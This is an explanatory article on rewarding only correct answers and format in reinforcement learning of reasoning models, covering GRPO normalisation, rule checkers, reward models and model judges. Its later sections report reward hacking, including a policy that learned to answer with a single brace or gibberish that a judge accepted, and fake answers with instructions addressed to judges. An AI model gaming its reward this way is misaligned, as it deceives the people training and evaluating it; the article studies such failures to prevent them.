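# Rewarding only correct answers and output format in reinforcement learning of reasoning models

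## How a reward trains a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it gives a final answer. Developers make one by training an ordinary language model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, an automatic procedure gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

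Many designers reward a model only for a correct final answer and perhaps for following the required layout, such as putting the working and the answer in separate tags. They don't reward clarity or brevity, though most readers would value both. The case for leaving these out rests partly on experiments and partly on the arithmetic of a popular training algorithm, which can make a very small extra reward influence the model as strongly as the reward for a correct answer.

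### From a score to a changed model

The policy is the language model being trained. Given a problem, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the output ends. A response is one complete output, including both the working and the answer. Because the draws are random, the same problem yields different responses, some right and some wrong, and training depends on this variety.

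In the standard formulation, described in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), each token is an action. When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token receives zero except the last, which receives the score for the whole response. A response of ten thousand tokens therefore produces only one score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that older training on example answers teaches the model to reproduce a given text token by token, whereas reinforcement learning works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

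For each response $o_i$ the algorithm works out which change in the model's parameters $\theta$ would make that exact response more probable, multiplies the change by a number $A_i$, and adds up the results:

$$\sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i)$$

The update makes a response more likely if its advantage, $A_i$, is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the update. Practical versions also limit how much one update can change the policy, and many penalize drift from a reference model, usually the model before this training.

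In the simplest versions, every token in a response gets the advantage computed for the whole response. Training therefore reinforces a mistake in a solution that reaches the correct answer as much as the step that fixed it. The method relies on averages over thousands of problems, so a behavior that appears more often in correct responses than in incorrect ones becomes more common, whether or not it caused the correct answers.

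### Scoring a response against its group

The algorithm at issue is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its predecessor needed a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how well the policy would normally do on a problem. GRPO gets that baseline by sampling. It draws a group of responses to the same problem (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025)) and compares each one with the rest:

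$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread.

If two of four responses are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each right response therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

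If only one of the four responses is right, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the three failures get −0.58 each. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that, in general, when a fraction $p$ of responses succeeds, a success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones therefore have advantages of large magnitude.

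If all four responses are wrong, every reward is 0, and so are the mean and standard deviation. (The software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) All four advantages are then 0, so the policy learns nothing from that problem. The same happens when all four responses are right. Some developers discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong response.

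Mroueh also proves that repeated rounds of GRPO with a 0/1 reward raise the probability of a right answer above the reference model's, provided the reference model sometimes succeeds. The proof assumes that each round finds the exact optimum, with a penalty for drift. Because the reward gives all right responses the same score, this optimum multiplies the probability of every right response to a problem by the same factor. If a terse correct solution was twice as likely as a rambling correct one in the reference model, it is still twice as likely afterwards. Real training departs from this ideal because a parameter change that favours one response also affects others, and because the original GRPO divides by response length.

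### What the division does to a small reward

Suppose a designer adds a small bonus for some other quality, and the four wrong responses now score 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. The mean is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0011, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A right answer in the group where half the answers were right had an advantage of +1. The bonus is roughly a thousandth the size of the correctness reward, yet it now influences the policy about as strongly as correctness did, on a problem where every answer was wrong.

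The algebra takes one line. Write each reward as $C + \lambda b_i$, where $C$ is the answer reward that all the responses share, $b_i$ is the extra quality and $\lambda$ is its coefficient. Then

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda (b_i - \bar b)}{\lambda \, s_b} = \frac{b_i - \bar b}{s_b}$$

where $\bar b$ and $s_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of the extra quality. $C$ disappears in the subtraction and $\lambda$ in the division, so a designer who cuts the bonus tenfold gets almost the same update. "Almost" because of the constant in the denominator. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, keep it in the formula, where it turns $s_b$ into $s_b + \epsilon/\lambda$, with $\epsilon$ at one millionth. Shrink the four bonuses another thousandfold, to between 0.000001 and 0.000004, and the top advantage falls only from 1.34 to 0.71.

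In a mixed group, the coefficient does not cancel. Adding the original four bonuses to the half-right group gives rewards of 1.001, 1.002, 0.003 and 0.004, and advantages of +0.999, +1.001, −1.001 and −0.999. The small bonus has a small effect here, as the designer presumably intended. A bonus too small to lift any wrong response above a right one is more or less safe in mixed groups, but it causes problems in unanimous groups, which would contribute nothing without it.

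There is a ceiling. In a group of $n$ responses no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$ in size, which is 1.73 for four responses and 3.87 for sixteen. Deviations from the mean sum to zero, so if one response lies a distance $d$ above the mean, the others together lie $d$ below it. The standard deviation is smallest when they share that shortfall equally, and it then equals $d/\sqrt{n-1}$. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which puts the ceiling slightly lower, at $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$.)

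One response that differs slightly from the rest of its group can receive an advantage at the ceiling. *CONCUR* (2026) gives the example of eight right responses, seven with the same side score and one with a slightly lower score. The lower-scoring response gets an advantage of −2.47, no matter how small the difference is. By the same convention, a wrong response in a half-right group of eight gets about −0.94 from an answer-only reward. Training would therefore push the right response down more than twice as hard as an ordinary wrong one.

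*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested this on language models acting as agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for finishing the task and 0 for failing. Wang added a small reward for predicting what the agent would observe next, with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The choice of coefficient made no visible difference. In all three runs, the largest advantages lay between 7 and 9, and the final success rate was 0 or 1%. The policy typically ended up predicting its observations almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of runs without the extra reward.

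That is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the setting is harsher than a mathematics run. Agents fail whole groups of long tasks early in training, and Wang's software pooled the values from every step of every attempt, up to about 200, which raises the ceiling to about 14. A run with sixteen responses per problem and one reward each would have a lower ceiling, which would limit how badly it could go wrong.

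The amplification is not always harmful. Gwak and Ritter trained a small model on 30 competition problems, rewarding agreement with the majority answer, and added a term of at most 0.05 that favoured a certain pattern in the model's uncertainty. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 2.08 percentage points over the same method without the term. The gain is modest and the model is small, but the result suggests that the effect depends heavily on what the extra term favours. The designer can no longer keep the term's influence small by giving it a small coefficient.

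The simplest fix is to skip the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends this variant when the easiest prompts seem to dominate the updates. Without the division, the four wrong responses above would have advantages between −0.0015 and +0.0015. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division helped when rewards were dense and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and exact. A correctness check gives sparse, exact rewards, so a designer who uses nothing else can keep the division without much worry. Most analyses of how the division affects small reward terms appeared after narrow rewards had become common, so it is safer to read them as a later argument for narrow rewards than as the original motive.

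### Rules, learned reward models and their mistakes

GRPO works with numerical rewards from any source. A rule-based check is hand-written code that extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one, or runs a program against a set of tests. A learned reward model is a neural network that scores responses. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), learned models are flexible and carry over between tasks, but they need costly data and are open to exploitation. Rules are simpler and usually more stable, but each works only for the task it was written for. *DeepSeekMath* combined the two approaches by training a reward model on labels that came from a rule.

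The verifier decides whether an answer is correct. It may be code or a language model that compares the answer with a reference. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, as when a program passes inadequate tests by luck. A false negative is a correct answer that it rejects, such as "0.5" when the code checks for "1/2". Even rare mistakes can have a large effect under GRPO. One false positive among four wrong responses gets an advantage of +1.73, the largest possible in a group of four, and one false negative among four right responses gets −1.73.

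A model can get the right answer by guessing. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) asked models what a woman in a street photograph was holding up, using three versions in which the object was a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote. Without a tool for zooming in, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna answered "smartphone" every time. That answer is correct for the first version, so a verifier should accept it, but the guess then earns the same reward as an answer based on a careful look.

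Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises but the work gets no closer to the real aim. For example, if a call centre pays staff for each call they finish, they will finish more calls, some of them by hanging up on the customer.

Researchers had measured this in learned reward models before reasoning models became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, and then optimised a policy against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. A follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), finds that the useful amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, so doubling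 it requires roughly squaring that number.

A confound is a feature that tends to go with correct answers but that a model can change without making the answer correct. For example, pupils who know more about a subject tend to write longer exam essays, but a pupil who knows little can also fill the pages. Suppose a designer sees the same pattern in a model's responses and adds a small bonus for length. In a group where every answer is wrong, the bonus can only favour the longest wrong response. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which scales these small differences up to the size that differences in correctness would have.

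## What the narrow reward contains, and the argument for keeping it narrow

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a bonus for length, or for anything else about the quality of the working. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the entire reward as a sum of two parts with equal weight:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer. For a mathematics problem, the model must put its answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, so that a program can find it and compare it with the reference answer. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. For a programming problem, software compiles the model's program and runs it on test cases. The format reward goes to responses that enclose their reasoning in a pair of tags. DeepSeek wanted the tags so that people could see where the reasoning began and ended, and could analyse it later. Neither reward used a learned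 reward model.

The policy began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to predict text on web pages and e-books. Developers usually train such a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that step. It used a short prompt to instruct the model to give its reasoning first and then its answer.

Suppose the accuracy and format rewards have equal weight and are each worth 0 or 1. If all four responses in a group are wrong but two have the required tags, those two get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, just as if only the first two had solved the problem. But once every response has its tags, the format reward adds the same amount to each score and drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean, so the policy then trains on accuracy alone.

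DeepSeek chose reasoning problems that a program could grade: 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 17,000 programming competition problems, 8,000 bug fixes and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. On the 30 problems of the 2024 edition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest level of MATH, an older set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Responses also grew longer, although the reward did not depend on length (the team did double the output limit late in the run). Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, which may partly reflect the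 longer text.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the work for *Nature*, objects in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that testing a model on a fixed set of problems can't show whether it is reasoning or remembering. Memory probably doesn't explain most of this gain. For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used mathematics problems from competitions held before 2023, and R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad that is more recent than the base model's training data.

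Kambhampati's other point, which is harder to answer, is that the base model must already have been good at guessing, or it would have learned nothing from the reward. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Some of the habits that appeared during reinforcement learning may therefore have existed in the base model and become more frequent because of the reward.

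### How a rule checks an answer

Suppose a problem asks for the side of a square whose diagonal is 1, and the reference answer is √2/2. The model first finds the area and boxes 1/2, then finds the side and boxes 1/√2.

The checker has to find the answer, read it and compare it with the reference. Math-Verify, a checking library from Hugging Face, starts by trying a list of text patterns, according to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The patterns run from specific ones, such as a boxed expression, to general ones, such as a bare number anywhere in the text. If a pattern matches more than once, the last match takes priority, so the checker picks 1/√2 over an earlier 1/2. It then converts the match into an expression in SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, and tries another match if the conversion fails. Finally, it compares the expression with the reference. Here the reference is √2/2, which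 equals 1/√2, so the response earns 1.

A cruder checker would give the same response a reward of 0. The reward code for competition mathematics in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses Math-Verify if the user has installed it. Otherwise it trims the whitespace and compares the characters, so the model earns the reward only if it writes the answer as the reference does. Training would then favour a particular notation as well as a correct solution, although the designer did not intend to reward notation.

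Designers often accept some grading errors for speed. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained with a light rule-based checker that used no symbolic algebra. For the final evaluation they added a small language model to catch correct answers that the rules rejected.

Rule-based checking also takes time and computing resources. DeepSeek's checker needed no GPU memory, but it was slow enough that the team ran it while the model was generating responses to hide the delay. Code takes the most work to check, because one problem can have hundreds of test cases. Researchers at the Chinese company Xiaomi built a separate system just to run the tests for *MiMo* (2025), a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters.

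Someone also has to write the tests. DeepSeek collected thousands of competition problems whose official tests were not public, and had a language model write programs that generated test inputs. The team discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then kept the remaining tests that caught known incorrect ones. Because this selection depends on which incorrect solutions the team had, a program that is wrong in some new way may still pass.

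An accuracy reward can also give partial credit while still measuring only whether a program works. DeepSeek rewarded a program only if it passed every test. Xiaomi's researchers worried that a model might then never receive a reward on hard problems, so they grouped the tests by difficulty, using the success rates of several models, and rewarded each group separately.

### Doing without the format reward

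Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also removed the format reward in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, giving a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the predecessor of GRPO. The models often followed the layout described in the prompt even before training, and they soon followed it almost always. The 32-billion-parameter model outperformed DeepSeek's run on the same base model after a tenth as many training steps. The algorithm and data also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format reward.

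A minimal reward can still be hacked wherever the check is weak, so Hu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that "minimal design leaves no room for potential reward hacking". They kept the risk down by choosing their problems carefully, removing multiple-choice and proof problems from their data because the rule could not evaluate them reliably. *MiMo*'s developers filtered out the same types of problem to reduce the risk of hacking.

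*Open-Reasoner-Zero* gave no separate reward for using answer tags, but its checker looked for the answer between them, so a correct answer outside the tags received no reward. This gave the model an incentive to use the answer tags, but no similarly direct incentive to put its reasoning in tags.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists 15 reward designs besides the company's own. Five reward accuracy alone, eight reward accuracy and format, and two reward accuracy and length.

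Designers still use narrow rewards in 2026, though the details vary. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied the R1-Zero approach to a model with a trillion parameters, withholds the format reward unless the response stops right after its last closing tag. In November 2026, *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) described a reward for models that handle images as well as text:

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

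Here the accuracy reward is zero unless the format is perfect. A correct answer in the right format scores 1, a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.1, and a correct answer without a valid reasoning block scores 0. A wrong answer can therefore score higher than a correct one because of its format, although format carries only a tenth of the weight. *What Broke & Why* recommends the opposite, with format counting only when the answer is right.

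### Where the name comes from

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" about two months before DeepSeek-R1 appeared. It kept the usual objective for training on human preferences, including the penalty for drift from the reference model, but replaced the learned reward model with a verification function that gave 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other. The report credits earlier work that used correct answers or the results of running code as a training signal, and *Tulu 3* made the method part of a general training recipe.

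About half of the 30,000 training problems were requests with constraints that a program could check, rather than mathematics problems, so "verifiable" covered following instructions as well as getting the right answer. The reward was also not quite narrow, because a response that ran out of space before it ended lost 10 points. The gains were modest compared with R1-Zero's. The smaller model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on a set of school mathematics problems, and the larger one stayed at 93.5%.

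*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, uses a similar phrase for a different method. A language model grades a response against written rules, such as whether a refusal includes an apology, and the grades are added to a learned reward model's score.

### The reasons designers give

DeepSeek says it avoided learned reward models because it had observed that they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process. It later documented a case of reward hacking in its own helpfulness reward model.

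DeepSeek also explains why it left the model's reasoning unconstrained, but it does so when discussing related decisions rather than the reward itself. It skipped the worked examples on the hypothesis that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". It kept the prompt to a bare structure so that it could observe how the model's reasoning developed naturally. DeepSeek doesn't apply either explanation to length, though both would naturally extend to a reward that ignores style and length.

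*DeepSeek-R1* does not state a reason for leaving a length term out of the reward. The closest it comes is a remark about PPO. PPO implementations usually subtract a small penalty at every token for drift from the reference model, so a longer response can build up a larger penalty. The paper warns that this may implicitly penalise length and stop responses from growing. GRPO puts the drift term directly in the training objective instead of in the reward. DeepSeek evidently saw a hidden penalty on length as a drawback.

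Other designers explicitly leave out length penalties. *MiMo* uses no additional rewards "such as format reward and length penalty reward". Its developers say they used only accuracy rewards "to avoid potential reward hacking", but they give no separate reason for omitting a length penalty. He et al. set a maximum length "rather than using explicit length penalty terms", which they suggest can create "adversarial pressure that models learn to game".

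*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) argues more forcefully for a narrow reward. The researchers want short responses, but they reward only accuracy and format, and they get brevity by having several problems share a fixed token budget. They object that an explicit length penalty penalizes every token, including those a correct solution needs, and in their trials it made training collapse.

The recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) interrupts the reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens. Replacing the interruption with a length penalty did not improve performance in a comparison that used 16,000 GPU-hours. This suggests that the penalty is unnecessary in this setup, but not that it is harmful.

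A designer can control response length without including it in the reward. A maximum length, a shared budget and an interruption all discourage long responses. A response that is cut off before it reaches an answer scores 0, as a wrong answer would.

The case against a format reward can be simply that it isn't needed. *RM-R1* (2025), which trains models to reason about which of two responses is better, tried a format reward and found that it made no significant difference. Its starting models had already learned to format responses properly.

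A reward based on rules rather than a learned model can still depend on length. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives much the same reason as DeepSeek for using rules, which is to avoid the hacking of neural reward models, but its reward also includes a length term and a penalty for repetition. Correct answers start to lose reward beyond 25,600 tokens, and incorrect ones lose reward if they are shorter than 3,702. The designers wanted concise correct answers and more thought where the model was failing.

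### The argument in five premises

None of these designers sets out the whole case for a narrow reward. Assembled from their reasons and those of later writers, it runs as follows:

1. Training raises whatever raises the reward.
2. Learned reward models have errors, and long training finds them.
3. Length and style are confounds, so paying for them buys something other than correctness.
4. A rule that checks the answer is hard to satisfy without solving the problem.
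5. Format and useful length develop without being paid for.

A designer can accept some of these premises and reject others. Microsoft's reward is consistent with the premises about learned models and answer checks, but not with the advice to leave length alone. Someone who doubts that format develops by itself can reward tags without rewarding style.

The first premise need only be that some sampled responses score well by an easier route than solving the problem. *What Broke & Why* overstates this when it says that "the model will always find the cheapest way to raise its score", because the algorithm can only reinforce tricks that appear in the responses it samples. The weaker premise is plausible whenever part of the reward is easy to earn, since adding tags is much easier than solving an olympiad problem. GRPO makes the problem worse by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards,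 which can amplify small differences in reward between responses.

The premise that a policy will exploit a learned reward model depends on the length of training as well as the reward model's accuracy. The policy must be able to find the reward model's errors, and training must last long enough for it to do so. DeepSeek used learned reward models for general questions in DeepSeek-R1, but only in the last 400 steps of training. The premise favours rules only if their errors are rarer or harder to exploit than those of learned reward models.

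*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits verifiable rewards with the "absence of reward model error" because the verifier is deterministic. But a deterministic verifier can still be wrong, and it will repeat the same mistake every time it checks the same answer. That consistency may make its mistakes easier to exploit, since a trick that works once will work again.

The premise about confounds holds only if the model can change the length of its reasoning more easily than it can get better at the problem. It could then earn a length bonus by padding, or avoid a length penalty by skipping steps, including steps that would have caught a mistake. These are different failures, so evidence about one doesn't show whether the other occurs. The premise would be at least partly wrong if extra reasoning causes correct answers instead of merely accompanying them, because a bonus might then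 encourage useful reasoning.

Shorter responses cost less to generate, and a designer who pays for the computing may happily give up a little accuracy for a large saving. That designer won't be persuaded by the objection that a length penalty rewards something other than correctness. A stronger objection would be that the penalty reduces accuracy too much, or that it fails to shorten responses in a useful way.

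Some problems are easier to get right by guessing than others. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right one time in a thousand. On a multiple-choice question with four options, it is right one time in four. About a quarter of DeepSeek's reasoning problems were multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options.

The premise also depends on correct reference answers, thorough tests and a model that can't see or alter either. *MiMo*'s developers dropped problems that advanced models could not solve, partly because the reference answers might be wrong. Even a perfect check would establish only that the answer is right. Kambhampati complained to Science News that rewarding outcomes gives no reason to think the model has learned a sound process.

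The last premise is that little is lost by keeping the reward narrow. This holds for format only if the model already produces the right layout some of the time when prompted, and correct answers appear in that layout often enough for training to favour it. A checker that looks for the answer only inside certain tags makes the second condition much more likely to hold.

The premise is harder to support for length, because longer responses must also be "useful". The extra tokens must help the model solve problems it would otherwise fail, and responses to easy problems should stay short. *Ring-Zero* reports that, without explicit control, responses kept growing even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly.

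## Learned reward models and model judges compared with rules

DeepSeek's evidence that a policy will exploit a learned reward model comes from DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero built for general use as well as reasoning. A rule can grade a mathematics answer but not a reply to someone who wants advice, so the team trained a reward model to score the helpfulness of such replies. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* shows that as the policy trained against this reward model, the reward rose while the policy got worse at problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

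The team trained the reward model on judgments from another language model, DeepSeek-V3. They had it compare each pair of replies four times, shuffling the order because a judge may favour whichever reply comes first. They then averaged the scores and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The reward model could therefore pick up any bias in DeepSeek-V3's preferences, and it would add errors of its own.

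To reduce reward hacking, DeepSeek mainly limited how long the policy trained against the reward model. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that more steps with them "may lead to reward hacking". The helpfulness model scored only the summary after the reasoning, so the policy could not raise its helpfulness score by making its reasoning look good. DeepSeek continued to use rules to grade mathematics, code and logic.

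The plot is a good reason for caution but weaker evidence of gaming. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on questions that needed no complex reasoning. The policy may have become more helpful in conversation and worse at programming simply because practice at one made it worse at the other. A direct test would have people rate the replies throughout training to see whether their ratings fell as the reward rose. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier run such a test, using a large reward model in place of people.

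DeepSeek also decided against process reward models for reasoning problems. These models score each step of the working, which gives the policy more guidance than one score at the end. But the policy then has many more scores to raise, and because steps have no reference answers, a step that only looks sound may score well. DeepSeek's warning about reward hacking includes process reward models, but its appendix covers only the helpfulness model, so it doesn't show how quickly a policy would learn to exploit step-by-step scores.

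The company did use a model judge to choose reasoning examples for supervised training. For some problems that rules couldn't grade, it gave DeepSeek-V3 the reference answer and the response, and kept the responses that DeepSeek-V3 accepted. Wrongly accepting a response there adds one bad example to a large collection, but in reinforcement learning it makes similar responses more likely at the next step, when the judge may accept them again.

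### Why reward models favour long replies

DeepSeek took another precaution with its 66,000 pairs. It made sure that the preferred and rejected replies had comparable lengths across the whole collection. The usual training objective for a reward model shows why this matters:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_c$ the chosen reply, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two replies' scores into a probability that the first is chosen. Suppose the longer reply is chosen in 60% of the pairs, and the reward model has learned nothing else that separates them. The loss is lowest when the longer reply scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A policy can gain that difference by writing longer replies, regardless of their content. If the longer reply is chosen in only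 half the pairs, the loss is lowest when the difference is $\ln 1 = 0$.

Balancing the lengths removes this incentive on average, but it can remain for particular kinds of request. For example, long replies might be preferred for explanations and short ones for translations, and the totals would still balance. The policy would then have an incentive to pad its explanations.

When DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, evaluators already knew that a reply's length could skew judgments of its quality. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the replies of two anonymous models, offered a ranking with "style control", which tries to separate the effect of length and formatting from that of content. When DeepSeek used GPT-4 Turbo to judge its model's replies on two benchmarks, it supplied only the final summaries, to reduce length bias.

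A much stronger judge doesn't remove the bias toward longer outputs. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, trained two models with about 8 billion parameters on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and chat, and compared several sources of reward. In one run, GPT-5 scored every response. They report that outputs from this run were 30% longer than those from runs that used rules for part of the reward.

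Their detailed results show an even larger gap. Qwen3-8B's average output length was 1,064 before training. It rose to 1,462 with GPT-5 as the judge, but fell to 986 with the researchers' own system, which picks or writes a reward for each task, and to 693 with rewards that people had chosen for each task. Outputs after training with the judge were therefore 48% longer than with the researchers' system and more than twice as long as with the human-chosen rewards, partly because those two alternatives made outputs shorter.

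It is less clear whether the extra length did any harm. The GPT-5 run had the best chat score, 78.3 out of 100 against 74.8 for the researchers' own system, but GPT-5 also awarded those scores. On school mathematics, where a program checked the numerical answers, the GPT-5 run scored 92.0% and the run with hand-chosen rewards scored 95.3%. On harder competition problems, the GPT-5 run scored higher, with 56.2% against 53.8%.

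With three of the smaller learned reward models in the study, Qwen3-8B's score on school mathematics fell from 32% to zero. The policy had started to put every answer in a box, while that test required a row of hash signs before the answer. With one of the three, a model built for translation, the score on the harder problems rose from 19.8% to 72.6%, the best result of any reward in the comparison. The policy could clearly still do mathematics, but the reward model rewarded it too little for following the instruction about hash signs. This looks more like a gap in what the reward model covered than "format hacking", the term Feng and colleagues use.

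### Checking mathematics with rules, models or both

Judging is easier for a model when the problem has a reference answer, because the model only has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rules and model judges on this task, first on a fixed set of responses and then as the reward in training.

They drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 responses from several models. GPT-4o labelled each response right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people checked 1,000 of these labels, including some from a science dataset, and agreed closely with GPT-4o.

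More than 99% of the answers accepted by the three rule-based checkers in the study were right. But the checkers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% in the worst case, which was a dataset of harder problems. For example, a checker may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or 0.5π with 90°.

The error rate was also higher for stronger models. They solve harder problems, which tend to have more complicated answers that can be written in more ways. In general science, Hugging Face's checker recognised only 47% of correct answers.

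These rejections harm training most on hard problems. If only one of sixteen responses is correct and the checker rejects it, the policy learns nothing from the response that should have received the largest possible advantage.

Huang and colleagues tried to recover the correct answers that rules miss by combining rules with a small language model in a hybrid, where the model checks only the responses the rules reject. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and no special training as a judge. On one dataset, it recognised half of the correct answers that the rules had missed, but 30% of the answers it accepted were wrong. These mistakes added little to the hybrid's overall errors because the model checked few responses. In the fixed test, hybrids found about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than rules alone did, and over 98% of the answers they accepted were right.

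A fixed test may overstate how well a hybrid works, because a strong model produced these responses. A weaker policy gets more problems wrong, so the rules send many more wrong answers to the judge, giving it more chances to accept one.

In training, the hybrid still did better than the rules alone. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 41.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. At their best checkpoints, the run with rules alone averaged 55.0% and the run with the hybrid averaged 57.3%. Most of the difference came from three of the six benchmarks, including AIME 2024, where the hybrid run scored 20.4% and the rules-only run scored 15.3%. On a set of olympiad problems, the two runs scored almost the same. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer. In general science, where the rules missed more correct answers, the hybrid run scored 3.6 points higher.

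The researchers then fine-tuned the same small model on examples of correct judgments, and it improved on the fixed test. Among the answers that rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, averaged over the four datasets, and a larger share of those it accepted were correct.

The judge was worse as a source of reward. The training reward jumped after about 450 iterations, but regrading a sample of responses from each checkpoint with GPT-4o showed no matching improvement, and later a steep fall. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with a long run of gibberish, which the judge often marked as correct. The run's best checkpoint scored 55.6%, barely above the score with rules alone, and the run later collapsed.

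This is much more direct evidence for the premise than DeepSeek's plot. The researchers measured the reward and a better estimate of correctness on the same responses, saw the two diverge, and found that the trick was the cause. The result also shows that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how reliable it will be in training, because such a test contains the kinds of answers that models normally give, which don't include an opening brace.

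### Why one judge failed and others held up

The untrained judge had a similar weakness, although no policy exploited it in these runs. Huang and colleagues paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of fake answer, including empty symbols, gibberish and instructions addressed to the judge. Empty symbols fooled the untrained judge 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned one 29.5%.

The researchers suggest that their policy was too weak to find the untrained judge's flaws. Chance may also have played a part, since a model solving mathematics problems rarely answers with a lone brace. The attack rates were so close that which run went wrong could have depended on what the policy happened to try. One clean run therefore doesn't show that a judge is safe.

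Larger judges were generally harder to fool, but not always. Averaged over the attacks, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of fake answers, while the mathematics version of the same size accepted 12.0%. One small mathematics model accepted 77.9% of the fake answers that came with an explanation of why they were supposedly right.

The design of the judge mattered more. Most of these judges are generative, meaning they write out some reasoning before giving a verdict, while a discriminative judge gives the verdict directly. The two discriminative judges in the study, both versions of a model called xVerify, accepted at most 1.1% of six representative kinds of fake answer. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. A fake answer can steer the reasoning that a generative judge writes, and training only on the final verdict may teach a model to ignore irrelevant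 text.

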